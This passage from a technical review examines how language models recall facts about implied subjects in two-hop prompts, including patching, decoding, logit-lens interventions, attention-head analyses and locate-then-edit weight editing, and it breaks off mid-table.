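Mu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Loop Query Handoff*, separated them in the Ouro models, which are looped transformers with four loops. Their prompts stated who had which box and what colour each box contained, then asked questions such as "What color is in Bob's box?", where the implicit subject is Bob's box. Mu and Wang took the attention queries at the last token from the third loop and inserted them into the same layers in the first loop, having chosen both loops in advance. Among questions that the model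 got wrong after one loop but right after three, this corrected 90% in the smaller model and 97% in the larger one. Queries from a different question corrected only 24% and 21%, about the rate expected by chance with four possible colours.

They then inserted queries from a donor prompt in which Bob had a different box. In 45% to 48% of cases, the model output the colour of that box in the receiving prompt. It output the donor prompt's answer in only 8% to 13%. The transplanted queries therefore more often carried information about which box to look up than about which colour to output. Some of the effect came from the position of the relevant line in the prompt, especially in the larger model. These facts were in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't show how the model would retrieve them from its weights. In two models without loops, moving late queries to earlier layers helped little,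 although Mu and Wang could shift them by at most 16 layers, compared with 48 in the smaller Ouro model.

The back-patching results also fit the suspicion of Balesni and colleagues that there is a format mismatch between lookups. The extra layers after a back-patch might convert "John Lennon" into a format the next lookup can use. When a back-patch corrects the answer, it shows that the model can benefit from more processing, but not whether the original run lacked the right weights or the right format.

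### Training the model to look back

Yu and colleagues examined failures in Llama2-7B on prompts with a different word order, such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is". They used 568 queries in which the source entity, the implicit subject and the answer are all people. Of three candidates, the model ranked the right answer (Leopold in the example) highest in 52.3% of cases, the implicit subject (Maria) in 42.4%, and the answer to the shortened query ("Mozart's spouse is") in 5.3%. Many of the failures thus occur after the model has found the implicit subject.

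Yu and colleagues trace these errors to the token "mother". Its vector is the same in "Mozart's mother is", where the right continuation is "Maria", so its upper layers contain information that promotes "Maria". If the last token reads this information around layer 28 of 32, only a few layers are left to look up Maria's spouse. These layers make "Leopold" more probable, but they raise "Maria" even more. Yu and colleagues say that this only partly agrees with the scheduling argument, since the late layers contain some of the necessary knowledge but it contributes too little to outweigh the implicit subject.

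Their remedy, back attention, is a trained counterpart to back-patching. The model first runs normally and keeps the vectors from all its layers. An added attention operation then lets a low layer read from higher ones:

B = softmax(h_s W_Q (h_t W_K)ᵀ / √d′) h_t W_V W_O

Here h_s contains the vectors that enter the low layer, and h_t the vectors from the higher layers. The matrices W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O are new and learned in training, and d′ is the length of a key vector. The model adds B to the input of the low layer and runs the forward pass again. Back attention can also use vectors from other tokens, while back-patching moves a vector between layers at a single token. For "Mozart's mother's spouse is", the trained model moved information from layers 27 to 30 at "mother" to layer 6 at the last token.

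Yu and colleagues added a back-attention mechanism at layer 6 and fine-tuned it on several reasoning datasets, including Biran and colleagues' two-hop queries. Accuracy on these queries rose from 11.5% to 47.8% in Llama 3 8B, from 8.8% to 42.7% in Llama 3.1 8B, from 6.5% to 37.0% in Llama 3.2 3B, and from 8.8% to 40.1% in Mistral 7B.

Because one trained mechanism handled all the queries, these gains don't depend on picking the best layers for each query afterwards. But the baseline models had no training on the task, so some of the gains may come from learning the question format or common answers. Isolating the benefit of reading from higher layers would require training a similar addition that can read only from its own layer. An arithmetic experiment comes closer to such a test. A one-layer transformer trained from scratch on sums of two and three numbers reached 83.8% accuracy, a two-layer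 one reached 92.5%, and a one-layer one with back attention reached 93.8%. This shows that reusing a layer can replace a second one on this task, but not that factual recall fails for lack of such reuse.

### Answers that appear before the implicit subject

If the hop-by-hop account is right, each implicit subject in a longer chain should appear in a later layer than the one before it, and the answer should appear last. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Layer-Order Inversion* on GPT-J (28 layers) and Llama 3 8B (32 layers). They used questions from MQuAKE, a benchmark that chains two to four facts, and analysed those for which the model answered both the full question and every single-hop question correctly. They decoded entities with the same Patchscopes prompt as Biran and colleagues.

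They mainly compared the layer where the final answer first appears at the last token with the layers where implicit subjects first appear at the last subject token. They call it a layer-order inversion when the answer appears in the earlier layer. The table gives the averages of these first layers before any filtering, along with the average for the first implicit subject at the last token.

| Model and hops | First implicit subject at the last subject token | First implicit subject at the last token | Answer at the last token |
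|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, two | 4.35 | 7.81 | 8.38 |
| GPT-J, three | 3.60 | 9.91 | 5.05 |
| GPT-J, four | 5.37 | 13.00 | 9.47 |
| Llama 3 8B, two | 4.61 | 11.81 | 10.11 |
| Llama 3 8B, three | 4.08 | 17.75 | 4.64 |
| Llama 3 8B, four | 5.61 | 19.43 | 4.24 |

Liu and colleagues report no inversion for two-hop questions, and by their measure the averages agree, since the first implicit subject appears at the last subject token well before the answer appears at the last token. By the same measure, the average answer appears before the first implicit subject only for four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, though some of the other answers appear before a later implicit subject in the chain. At the last token alone, however, the answer appears before the first implicit subject in every row except two-hop questions in GPT-J. The result for two-hop questions in Llama 3 8B matches the order in Biran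 and colleagues' table.

In a second analysis of Llama 3 8B, Liu and colleagues use only questions for which both the first implicit subject and the answer could be decoded, which avoids comparing averages over different cases. The answer appeared in a strictly earlier layer than the subject in 37.2% of two-hop, 46.0% of three-hop and 69.8% of four-hop questions. More than a third of the individual questions therefore show an inversion even where the averages do not. The percentages are based on 258, 185 and 116 questions, roughly half of those answered correctly.

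Some of these early answers may be noise. Patchscopes often produces random text when the vector comes from a very early layer, and a common country or city can match the answer by accident. Liu and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the 10% of generated texts most similar to the question. For four-hop questions in Llama 3 8B, the answer's average lead over the first implicit subject then shrank from 1.4 layers to 0.2 or 0.8, depending on how they applied the filter. A better control would count how often the same names appear when the vectors come from unrelated prompts. The questions may also allow shortcuts, since a model that knows each fact doesn't necessarily use them all.

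To test whether the early information at the last token affects the output, Liu and colleagues ran each question normally and then again with noise on the source entity. They replaced one vector in the normal run with its noisy counterpart and measured the loss in the answer's probability:

IE(i, l) = P(correct | clean run) − P(correct | noisy vector at token i, layer l)

This experiment reverses the causal tracing of Meng and colleagues, who restored clean vectors in a noisy run. In GPT-J, changing early-layer vectors at the last few tokens lowered the answer's probability more than changing them at the source entity did, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama 3 8B, changing the last tokens had much less effect than changing the source entity. GPT-J's last tokens therefore carry information about the source entity from the early layers on, and the answer depends on it. But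 the noise changes everything those tokens have received about the source entity, so the experiment doesn't show that they carry the answer itself.

Liu and colleagues explain their results with a probabilistic version of the recall-and-extract account by Geva and colleagues. In their version, MLP sublayers in the early layers recall many facts with different probabilities, including facts that belong to later hops. The words read so far can make the final answer more likely before the model has worked out each implicit subject. Attention in the upper layers then extracts the relevant information. They write the probability of the answer as a sum over possible paths π:

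P(answer | prompt) = Σ_π P(π | prompt) · P(answer | π, prompt)

One path may go through each implicit subject in turn while another leads directly to the answer. On this view, hop-by-hop recall is the most probable path for some questions, and a shortcut occurs when the direct path decides the answer. The view also holds that back-patching works because it strengthens early recall that was too weak. This account fits the mixed results, but it would also fit almost any order in which the implicit subjects and the answer appeared in the hidden states. Liu and colleagues describe their interpretation of the early signals as a hypothesis.

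A model can also represent several possible implicit subjects at once, and still do so before it represents the answers. *Distributional reasoning in LLMs* (2024) found that the middle layers activate a small set of possible intermediate answers, such as several countries, and the output layers then activate a matching set of final answers, such as their capitals. On average, the intermediate activations explained at least 50% of the variance in the final ones. This supports the idea of parallel paths, but the steps still occur in the order that the hop-by-hop account predicts.

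Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, looked for that order without decoding names. If a model handles successive hops in successive layers, longer chains should make more use of the deeper layers. They skipped layers in Llama 3.1 models, measured how much this changed later computations, and calculated the average depth of the layers that mattered. On MQuAKE, this depth didn't depend on the number of hops. They also tested individual prompts by erasing the vector at one token and layer at a time. In a sum with several steps, the tokens for later steps didn't stay important into deeper layers than the other tokens did, which suggests that the model wasn't solving the steps in order. The result for a two-hop question was less clear, though the second half of the layers again showed little sign of useful intermediate work. An average over whole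 prompts could miss a short lookup in a few layers, so these results are stronger evidence against a general shift to deeper layers than against a second lookup in any given query.

### What decoding can and cannot establish

When Patchscopes recovers "John Lennon" at the token "Imagine", the vector there must contain enough information for the model to produce his name. But the model may not yet be using him as the subject of the next lookup. In single-hop recall, the early layers add many facts about a subject to its last token, and the performer is an obvious fact to add to "Imagine". Patchscopes might therefore recover the same name from "The release date of Imagine is", even though that prompt doesn't mention the performer. Showing that the words "the performer of" matter would require comparing prompts that name the same song but use different relations.

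The second run can also add information that the vector lacks. The vector from layer 8 may have contained only the song and the relation, and the second run may have found the performer. Ghandeharioun and colleagues note that the success of a Patchscope depends on how the inserted information spreads to other tokens and layers in the second run. Decoding the performer from layer 8 is therefore evidence that the song and the relation were present there, but weaker evidence that the model had already found the performer.

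*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) tests how much the reading model contributes. Li and colleagues trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on invented people and used it to read vectors from a copy that had never learned about them. A faithful method should have found nothing, but Patchscopes produced the invented attributes in 24% to 50% of cases, depending on the attribute. Some of these matches were probably luck, because each attribute had at most ten possible values and a match at any layer counted. Without the extra training, the reading model couldn't recover another set of invented attributes that the model being read had learned. On real facts, Llama 3.1 8B scored 64% when given the original text and the question, compared with 38% when it read the internal vectors through Patchscopes.

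Biran and colleagues used the same model to produce and decode the vectors, so no outside knowledge could enter. They consider their decoding rates lower bounds because the method misses some entities that are present. But the rates are lower bounds only if the method doesn't also find entities that are absent from the vector. That error is possible even when the same model is used for both steps.

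Failure to decode a subject is also weak evidence that the hidden states don't encode it, as it was for the named subjects that Hochman and colleagues studied. For 29% of the queries that LLaMA 2 13B answered correctly, Patchscopes didn't recover the answer from any layer at the last token, even though the model produced the answer from that same token.

*Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) uses probes, which are classifiers trained to read an entity from a vector. Because decoding an entity doesn't show that the model uses it, the paper adds a causal intervention. If changing "John Lennon" to "Paul McCartney" inside the model also changed its answer from "Yoko Ono" to McCartney's spouse, that would be much stronger evidence that the model uses the implicit subject.

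Biran and colleagues also don't report the single-hop baseline needed to show that implicit subjects lead models to recall facts in later layers. In LLaMA 2 13B, the answer to a two-hop query first appears at the last token around layer 17 of 40, but they don't give the corresponding layer for a single-hop query that names its subject, such as "The spouse of John Lennon is".

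## Interventions on prompts that imply the subject

Decoding can show that a vector contains information about "Spain". To find out whether the model uses that information, an experimenter has to change it and see how the model's answer, "Madrid", is affected. Zhang and colleagues (ICML 2025) did this in GPT-J, and the results are the main evidence for their claim that implicit subjects lead to recall from deep layers. Other researchers have swapped, added or blocked implicit subjects in other models. Together these experiments are good evidence that models use implicit subjects, but much weaker evidence that the facts then come from different layers.

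### Logit-lens curves in GPT-J

Zhang and colleagues took single-hop and two-hop prompts from MQuAKE and kept those that GPT-J, which has 28 layers, could answer without worked examples. The prompts were unfinished sentences such as "The author of Paradiso is a citizen of", where the implicit subject is Dante Alighieri and the answer is Italy. Zhang and colleagues describe no filter for shortcuts, although they acknowledge that a model might merge the two relations into one and go straight from *Paradiso* to Italy.

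They first applied the logit lens to the last token at every layer. Because the probabilities differ greatly between layers, they rescaled them for each word:

Info(l, j) = (p_l[j] − p_min[j]) / (p_max[j] − p_min[j])

Here p_l[j] is the probability of token j at layer l, and p_min[j] and p_max[j] are its lowest and highest probabilities at any layer. The implicit subject's curve peaked in layers 15 to 17, and the answer's curve peaked in layers 21 to 24. In single-hop prompts, the subject's curve had no clear peak before the answer's curve began to rise.

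The hop-by-hop account predicts this order, and Biran and colleagues also report that the answer mostly emerges after the implicit subject. But Liu and colleagues often found the reverse order at the last token. The rescaling also hides how strong each signal is. If "Dante" never rose above 0.1% probability and "Italy" reached 60%, both curves would still peak at 1.

The contrast with single-hop prompts is also uncertain. *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) summarizes earlier work by Merullo and colleagues on prompts such as "The capital of France is". They found that the top decoded tokens first converge on "France", and deeper layers then apply something like a "get capital" function. A named subject can therefore also become readable before the answer, so decoding "Spain" before "Madrid" doesn't by itself indicate that the model had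 to infer Spain.

### Lowering the implicit subject's logits

The main experiment tests whether the answer depends on the implicit subject at the last token. For the Picasso prompt, it works as follows:

1. The experimenter takes the last token's vector h at one layer and computes its logits, s = W_U h.
2. In a copy of these logits, s\*, the experimenter sets "Spain" to the lowest value of any token and leaves everything else unchanged.
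3. The experimenter then looks for a new vector h\* whose logits are as close as possible to s\*:

   h\* = h + argmin_Δ ‖W_U(h + Δ) − s\*‖²

4. The model continues from h\*, and the experimenter measures how much probability the answer has lost in the final output:

   IE_h = P(Madrid | normal run) − P(Madrid | run with h\*)

A vector in GPT-J has 4,096 entries and the vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so the experimenter can't lower "Spain" without also moving other logits. Zhang and colleagues used an approximation that pushes h away from the row of W_U that belongs to "Spain". If w_Spain is that row, the size of the push is

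(s[Spain] − s_min) / ‖w_Spain‖²

times w_Spain, which is just enough to bring the logit of "Spain" down to the minimum, s_min. The rows for "Spain" and "Madrid" probably point in partly similar directions, so the push would also remove some of "Madrid". To prevent this, the method adds back some of the row for "Madrid", in an amount that keeps the answer's probability at that layer the same. If "Madrid" then loses probability in the final output, the loss should come from what the later layers do with the changed vector.

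| Measurement at the last token, two-hop prompts | Layers (of 28) | Share of the depth |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit subject's logit-lens peak | 15–17 | 54–61% |
| Answer's logit-lens peak | 21–24 | 75–86% |
| Answer falls when the whole vector loses the implicit subject | 17–19 | 61–68% |
| Answer falls when the MLP vector loses the implicit subject | 17–21 | 61–75% |

Lowering the implicit subject in layers 17 to 19 clearly reduced the probability of the answer. As a control, Zhang and colleagues lowered a randomly chosen irrelevant token, which had no significant effect at any layer. In single-hop prompts, lowering the subject at the last token had no significant effect except at the input layer.

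This is the strongest result in the paper. It shows that GPT-J's answer depends on something at the last token that lies in the direction of "Spain", which decoding alone could not show. Any shortcuts among the prompts would have weakened the effect, so the lack of a filter for them doesn't explain it.

The control is too easy to pass, though. An irrelevant word usually has a lower logit than "Spain", so lowering it to the minimum changes the vector less. A fairer control would push the vector equally far toward another country. The plots also show negative effects as zero, which hides any layers where removing the subject made the answer more probable. The main weakness is that the experiment only removes information, so the edit may simply have damaged the vector. Replacing "Spain" with "Italy" and getting "Rome" instead of "Madrid" would have ruled that out.

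### The input or the output of the MLP sublayer

Zhang and colleagues base their claim about layers on a second experiment, in which they applied the same edit to the MLP sublayer. The effect appeared in layers 17 to 21, and they concluded that the model uses the implicit subject to retrieve the answer from deeper MLP sublayers. They report a consistent result for LLaMA 2 7B. Whether their conclusion follows depends on where they made the edit.

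According to the main text of the preprint, they edited the sublayer's output, m_l. They also measured the effect at the same place, using the answer's probability according to the logit lens:

IE_m = p(Madrid | m_l) − p(Madrid | m_l\*)

If that is what they did, the calculation doesn't pass through the MLP's weights. It removes "Spain" from a vector and measures how much "Madrid" is left. This can produce an effect even if the sublayer never looks up a capital.

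Suppose the logit of "Spain" is 12 and the lowest logit is −8, so the edit has to lower "Spain" by 20. If lowering "Spain" by one point lowers "Madrid" by 0.3, because their rows in W_U are similar, then "Madrid" falls by 6. An irrelevant word such as "table" might start at 0, so the edit would lower it by only 8. If each of those points lowered "Madrid" by 0.01, "Madrid" would fall by 0.08. These numbers are invented, but they show how the experiment could yield a clear effect for the implicit subject and almost none for the control without any lookup. The effect would be largest in layers whose MLP output points strongly towards "Spain".

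The correction that keeps the answer's probability fixed doesn't solve this problem. IE_m is the change in that probability, so applying the correction to m_l would make the measured effect close to zero by construction.

Editing the sublayer's input would be much more informative. If removing "Spain" from the vector that enters the MLP reduced "Madrid" in the vector that comes out, that would show that this sublayer's weights turn "Spain" into "Madrid". The preprint mentions the input only in the appendix caption for the single-hop control. If the two-hop experiment edited the output and the control edited the input, the two results are not comparable. If both edited the input, the inference about MLP sublayers is much stronger, but the main text and its formula describe the experiment incorrectly.

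The experiment on the whole vector avoids this problem because it measures the answer after all the remaining layers have run. But those layers contain both attention heads and MLP sublayers, so the experiment can't show which of them retrieve "Madrid". Other work suggests that MLP neurons take part. *ACE*, a paper on editing facts, reports from a causal analysis that implicit subjects act as "query neurons", which activate "value neurons" in successive layers until enough information about the answer has accumulated. On that account, the second fact comes from a series of layers rather than a single deep location.

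### Depth and position change together

Zhang and colleagues rely on earlier studies for the other half of their contrast, shallow recall for named subjects. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) is the closest comparison because it traced recall in GPT-J itself. It found the same pattern as in GPT-2 XL, with MLP sublayers mattering at the last subject token and attention at the last token of the prompt.

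The contrast therefore compares a named subject at its own token with an implicit subject at the last token:

| Position | Prompt names the subject | Prompt implies the subject |
|---|---|---|
| Last subject token | MLP sublayers in early and middle layers matter (Meng and colleagues) | Zhang and colleagues did not test this |
| Last token | Lowering the subject has no significant effect after the input layer (Zhang and colleagues) | Lowering the subject reduces the answer's probability in layers 17 to 19 (Zhang and colleagues) |

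The shallow result and the deep result are in opposite corners of the table. They differ in prompt, position, layer and method: causal tracing restores a complete vector, while Zhang and colleagues remove one direction from it. The single-hop control in the lower left corner is valuable because it keeps the position the same. It suggests that when the prompt names Spain, the model doesn't need "Spain" at the last token in a form that the logit lens can read. That fits the three-stage account, in which attention moves "Madrid" from the subject's position. But the last token may also receive the subject in a format that doesn't align with the output row for "Spain", and lowering that row's logit would then leave that information in place.

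Position alone could also explain some of the depth at which models look up facts about implied subjects. When the prompt names Spain, a model can look up the capital at the token "Spain" from the first layers on. In "the country where Pablo Picasso holds citizenship", the description ends just before the last token, and the model needs several layers to identify the country. It then has to look up the capital late in the prompt and fairly high in the network, even if lower layers could have done so equally well.

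A cleaner comparison would use prompts with the same ending, such as "The author of Paradiso is a citizen of" and "Dante Alighieri is a citizen of", so that the relation that leads to "Italy" follows the subject in both. An experimenter could hold the MLP outputs in layers 17 to 21 at corrupted values, first only at the last token and then only at the end of the name or title, and repeat this for the early layers. If the deep MLP sublayers at the last token mattered much more for the *Paradiso* prompt, that would support a real difference between named and implicit subjects. If they mattered equally for both prompts, the apparent difference would come from which tokens and layers earlier researchers had tested.

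The noise experiments of Liu and colleagues could provide this comparison, because they covered every token and layer. The strong effect of early layers at GPT-J's last few tokens already shows that a late position doesn't always go with a deep layer. But Liu and colleagues did not make the same map for matching single-hop prompts. Zhang and colleagues varied position and depth separately in their editing experiments, but editing tests which weights can change an answer rather than which weights normally produce it.

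"Deep" also needs some qualification. Layers 17 to 21 are upper-middle layers, 61% to 75% of the way up GPT-J. Geva and colleagues found that in the same model, a named subject's own tokens remain influential until roughly layer 19. In Agarwal's four models, a named subject began to determine the last token's vector between 63% and 89% of the way up. The implicit subject in GPT-J therefore affects the answer at about the depth where information from a named subject reaches the last token, or slightly earlier.

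### Swapping Texas for California

Replacing an implicit subject is a stronger test than removing it, because the experimenter can predict the new answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic did this with the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The implicit subject is Texas, and Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Austin".

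They first broke the model's internal activity down into features, patterns that each tend to represent one recognizable concept. To do so, they trained a more interpretable substitute for the model's MLP sublayers. They then calculated how strongly each feature contributes to later ones. In the resulting graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The word "capital" activates features that promote the names of capitals, and these combine with the Texas features to promote "Austin".

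Because this graph describes the substitute, Lindsey and colleagues tested it by intervening in the original model. They suppressed the Texas features and activated features for another place, recorded from other prompts. With features for California, the model answered "Sacramento", and with features for Georgia it answered "Atlanta". The method also worked for places that are not US states, although some of these swaps required stronger activation. Features for China produced "Beijing", and those for the Byzantine Empire produced "Constantinople".

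A damaged vector might make "Austin" less probable, but it would be very unlikely to produce the right capital for each new place. The swaps are therefore better evidence of a second step than the GPT-J experiment. They also show that the model can use the same step for different subjects, as we would expect if it applies "capital of" to whatever place it has inferred.

The graph also contains a direct path from Dallas to "Austin" that bypasses Texas. Both paths contribute to the answer, so asking whether a model uses a shortcut or two-hop recall for a given prompt can be misleading.

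The Dallas experiment is less informative about layers. Anthropic has not published how many layers Claude 3.5 Haiku has, so we can't compare the second step's relative depth with that of layers 17 to 21 in GPT-J. To test the contrast between shallow and deep recall, we would also need to know whether the model uses the same features and weights to get from Texas to "Austin" when the prompt names Texas.

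### Adding a missing subject

Another test is to add the implicit subject when a model fails on a two-hop prompt. If the model fails because the subject is missing or too weak, this should help. *Towards Interpreting Language Models* (Sakarvadia, 2024) describes a method for doing so called memory injection, which Sakarvadia and colleagues introduced in 2023.

"Memory Injections" (Sakarvadia et al., 2023) compares what attention heads add to the residual stream in prompts that name the subject and in matching prompts that only describe it. One of these heads is head 8 in layer 9 of GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers. The paper then adds the missing name to the model's activations. For a prompt about the largest coral reef system in the world, it converts "The Great Barrier Reef" into a vector, multiplies the vector by a chosen strength and adds it at layer 9, without changing the model's weights.

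Injecting a relevant memory into a suitable attention layer often made the right answer more probable, by up to 424%. This increase is relative, so it would raise a probability of 1% to 5.24%, which might still be too low for the model to output that answer. The averages exclude prompts whose change was more than two standard deviations from the mean.

The experiments covered several versions of GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, as well as GPT-J, and used handwritten prompts and prompts from an existing dataset. Sakarvadia also injected random words, including nouns, verbs and adjectives, to check whether any added word would help. But these random injections used the layer and strength that worked best for the relevant memories, which gives the relevant ones an advantage. A stricter test would choose the layer and strength on one set of prompts and compare relevant and random words on another.

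When an injection at layer 9 of 12 works, the later layers can use the name to make the answer more probable. This matters for the scheduling argument of Biran and colleagues because it suggests that a subject that becomes available three quarters of the way through the network is not always too late. But the later layers may not be looking up a fact. "The Great Barrier Reef" is closely associated with "Australia", so adding its name might promote "Australia" whatever the prompt is about. An experimenter could test this by injecting the same name into a prompt about a different property of the reef and checking whether the answer changes to match. As with the back-patching experiments, a successful injection also doesn't show that the model normally reaches the answer this way.

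### Attention heads that carry an inferred subject

In *Bridge Routing Heads*, Kim, Choe and colleagues (2026) looked for the attention heads that carry an implicit subject into the final answer. Their method compares named and implied subjects more directly than most. They tested Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B on two-hop questions in English, Korean, Chinese, Japanese and Spanish, which they built from Wikidata in the same way as Biran and colleagues.

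The researchers kept a question in a given language only if the model answered both single-hop questions correctly in that language. The model also had to fail both shortcut versions of the question, one without the source entity and one without the first relation, in all five languages. Llama correctly answered 3,538 of its 10,059 remaining English questions, or about 35%. Even a model with 70 billion parameters therefore failed most two-hop questions when it knew both facts but could not easily use a shortcut.

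For each attention head, Kim and colleagues estimated how much the right answer depends on the head in three conditions:

- **First hop.** The question gives the source entity and asks for the implicit subject, such as a person's country.
- **Two-hop.** The question gives the source entity and asks for the final answer, such as the currency of that country.
- **Second hop.** The question names the country and asks for its currency.

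They standardized the estimates within each condition, so that an average head gets a score of zero, and combined them:

Score = z(first hop) + z(two-hop) − z(second hop)

A head gets a high score if it matters when the model has to infer the country but not when the question names it. For example, a head with standardized values of 1, 3 and 0 would score 4, while a head with values of 1, 3 and 3 would score only 1 because it is equally important when the question names the country.

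The second-hop and two-hop questions need the same final fact, so this subtraction addresses the comparison that the GPT-J experiments leave open. But the two-hop estimate alone ranks the heads in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.962. Kim and colleagues say that the other two terms mainly narrow the candidates to heads specific to combining facts. Some of the selected heads could still be important when the prompt names the subject.

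Kim and colleagues then tested the candidate heads causally by replacing each head's output with its average over other prompts. They dropped the heads whose replacement did not make the right answer less probable. This left a group of heads shared by all five languages and separate groups for individual languages. Replacing the outputs of the whole shared group increased the models' prediction error on two-hop questions 39 to 89 times as much as replacing random groups of the same size from the same layers.

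This is strong evidence that the heads matter for two-hop questions. But the test of the whole group uses only two-hop questions that the model answers correctly. If replacing the same heads impaired answers to questions that name the country just as much, they would be general recall heads. Testing both kinds of question would show how much the heads' effect depends on the model having to infer the subject.

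Kim and colleagues also multiplied the shared heads' outputs by 1.25, 1.5 or 2 on questions that a model answered correctly in English but not in another language. This corrected up to 51.7% of the failures. Since the model could recall and combine the facts in English, at least some failures seem to result from a weak signal rather than a missing fact. The strengthened signal might represent the country or an answer that the model has already retrieved. Patchscopes could often help distinguish these possibilities, but Kim and colleagues used it only to check the language-specific heads, and they decoded the whole layer's vector, which contains much more than one head's output.

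They also copied the outputs of MLP sublayers at the last token from a question in one language into the same question in another. This changed the prediction very little in the early layers, but the effect grew from about layer 60 of 80. The two questions have the same answer in different languages, so the late MLP sublayers may only be determining the language of the answer rather than recalling the fact.

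### Whether later layers build on earlier results

In the hop-by-hop account, an earlier layer finds the subject and a later layer uses it to find the answer. If this happens in the upper half of a network, the layers there should depend on one another's results. Csordás and colleagues found little sign of such dependence in their layer-skipping experiments, most of which used Llama 3.1 70B and ten maths word problems.

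Skipping a layer in the lower half of the network had a considerable effect on later layers, but skipping one in the upper half had much less. Skipping an upper layer also had almost no effect on the processing of later tokens, though it still mattered for predicting the next word. From around the middle of the network, logit-lens readings moved steadily towards the final prediction. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the upper half mostly refines the probabilities of the next word, with each layer working largely independently of the others.

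This may be less contradictory than it seems. Suppose "Spain" is available at the last token by layer 17 of GPT-J. Layers 18 to 21 could each read it and add a little to "Madrid" without using the others' results. Skipping one would then weaken the answer but leave the rest of the process mostly unchanged. An upper half that works this way could perform one lookup but would have difficulty with a long chain of them. That would fit the sharp drop in accuracy that Detkov and colleagues found for longer chains, though nobody has tested this explanation directly.

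The finding of Csordás and colleagues that longer MQuAKE questions don't use deeper layers is also less relevant to the second lookup than it first appears. It rests on 20 random questions for each number of hops and on a depth score:

d = Σ (l × e_l) / Σ e_l

where e_l measures the effect of layer l. If only layers 10 and 20 mattered and both had the same effect, for example, the score would be 15. But e_l counts only effects on tokens that come after the ones where the experimenters skipped the layer. A lookup at the last token that goes straight into the next word has little influence on later tokens, so the score could miss exactly the kind of recall that Zhang and colleagues describe.

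Curth, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) revisited the question in *Do Transformers Use Their Depth Adaptively?*, using a task with single-word answers. Their prompts were short family stories. In one, Michael has a son called John, John has a sister named Elizabeth, and the model had to say how Elizabeth is related to Michael. The stories contained 2 to 10 relations, with 100 test stories for each length. The models had up to 14 billion parameters.

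Using the logit lens, Curth and colleagues found that words for family relations became readable about two thirds of the way up the models. In several larger models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, accuracy began to rise several layers earlier for shorter stories than for longer ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference. This is some evidence that larger models need more layers for longer chains, contrary to what Csordás and colleagues found.

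Activation patching gave a less straightforward result. Curth and colleagues changed one relation in a story, for example from "brother" to "father", and then restored the original vector at one token and layer at a time. In longer stories, information about the changed relation spread to other tokens at earlier layers than in shorter ones. On average, it also reached the last token earlier, but this did not hold in stories with a wider range of relations. The models thus used more layers to combine information in longer stories partly by starting earlier and partly by continuing into deeper layers.

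The task also differs from factual recall because the prompt contains all the facts about Michael, John and Elizabeth, and the model has to supply only general knowledge, such as that a son's sister is a daughter. The results therefore concern how models combine facts rather than where they store them.

Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on the task in two ways, changing either all the weights or only small additions to the attention sublayers. Changing all the weights made the models' use of depth much clearer. The correct answer appeared later for longer stories, and the models used more of their layers to combine information. But they lost their general language ability and did worse on stories longer than those in training. The models with limited changes kept their language ability and handled longer stories well, but their answers became readable at about the same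 depth for every length. Curth and colleagues suggest that a general-purpose model has to reserve some layers for other work, such as assembling words from tokens in the early layers, which limits how many it can use for a chain of reasoning.

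## Editing a fact to test where it is stored

Editing changes a model's weights, so it tests where a fact is stored more directly than patching does. Suppose a researcher edits the early layers of GPT-J to make Hartford the capital of Spain. If every prompt relies on those layers for the capital, the model should answer "Hartford" to both "The capital city of Spain is" and the Picasso prompt. If the Picasso prompt relies on deeper layers, the model should still answer it with "Madrid".

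In tests of this kind by Zhang and colleagues, the edited model mostly kept giving the old answer when the prompt only implied the subject. But an edit can fail for reasons other than the depth of the edited layer, and it can also succeed in a layer that never stored the fact.

### How to rewrite a fact in an MLP sublayer

Researchers call the methods in these experiments "locate-then-edit". They change the second of the two matrices in an MLP sublayer, here called W. The vector that W multiplies, k, contains the coefficients of all the sublayer's memories, so the sublayer's output is v = Wk. (The editing literature calls k the key, although for Geva and colleagues a key was one row of the first matrix.) An edit has four steps:

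1. The researcher chooses one or more layers, often with the help of causal tracing.
2. The model reads the edit prompt, "The capital city of Spain is", and the researcher records k at the last subject token, "Spain".
3. Gradient descent finds a new output v\* that makes the model answer "Hartford". It raises the probability of "Hartford" after the edit prompt, with various texts placed in front, and penalizes changes in how the model continues "Spain is a".
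4. The researcher adds a matrix Δ to W so that (W + Δ)k is close to v\*, while the outputs for other keys change as little as possible.

For the fourth step, the methods MEMIT and PMET minimize

λ‖ΔK₀‖² + ‖(W + Δ)K_E − V_E‖²

The columns of K₀ are keys from ordinary text, whose outputs should stay the same. The columns of K_E are the keys of the edited facts, and those of V_E are their new values. The number λ sets how strongly the method protects the old outputs. The solution is

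Δ = R K_Eᵀ (C₀ + K_E K_Eᵀ)⁻¹, where R = V_E − W K_E and C₀ = λK₀K₀ᵀ

R is the gap between the outputs the researcher wants and the ones the layer currently gives. Because the formula balances two aims, the edited layer produces v\* only approximately. ROME, the single-fact method of Meng and colleagues, produces it exactly:

Δ = (v\* − Wk) uᵀ, where u = C⁻¹k / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

Here C serves the same protective purpose as C₀. This Δ has rank one, so its rows are all multiples of a single row, uᵀ.

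In an invented example, keys have two entries and outputs have three, which stand for Madrid, Paris and Hartford. The key for Spain is (1, 0) and the key for France is (0.6, 0.8). W has the rows (2, −1.5), (0, 2.5) and (0, 0), so it maps Spain's key to (2, 0, 0) and France's to (0, 2, 0). The new output for Spain should be v\* = (0, 0, 2), which is the current output plus (−2, 0, 2).

If the edit protects no keys, C is the identity matrix and u is (1, 0). The edit then gives the right output for Spain, but France's key overlaps with Spain's, so the output for France also moves towards Hartford. Using France as the only protected key in the MEMIT and PMET formula gives u = (1, −0.75). The dot product of u with Spain's key is 1 and with France's key is 0, so the edit doesn't change the output for France.

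| | Output for Spain | Output for France |
|---|---|---|
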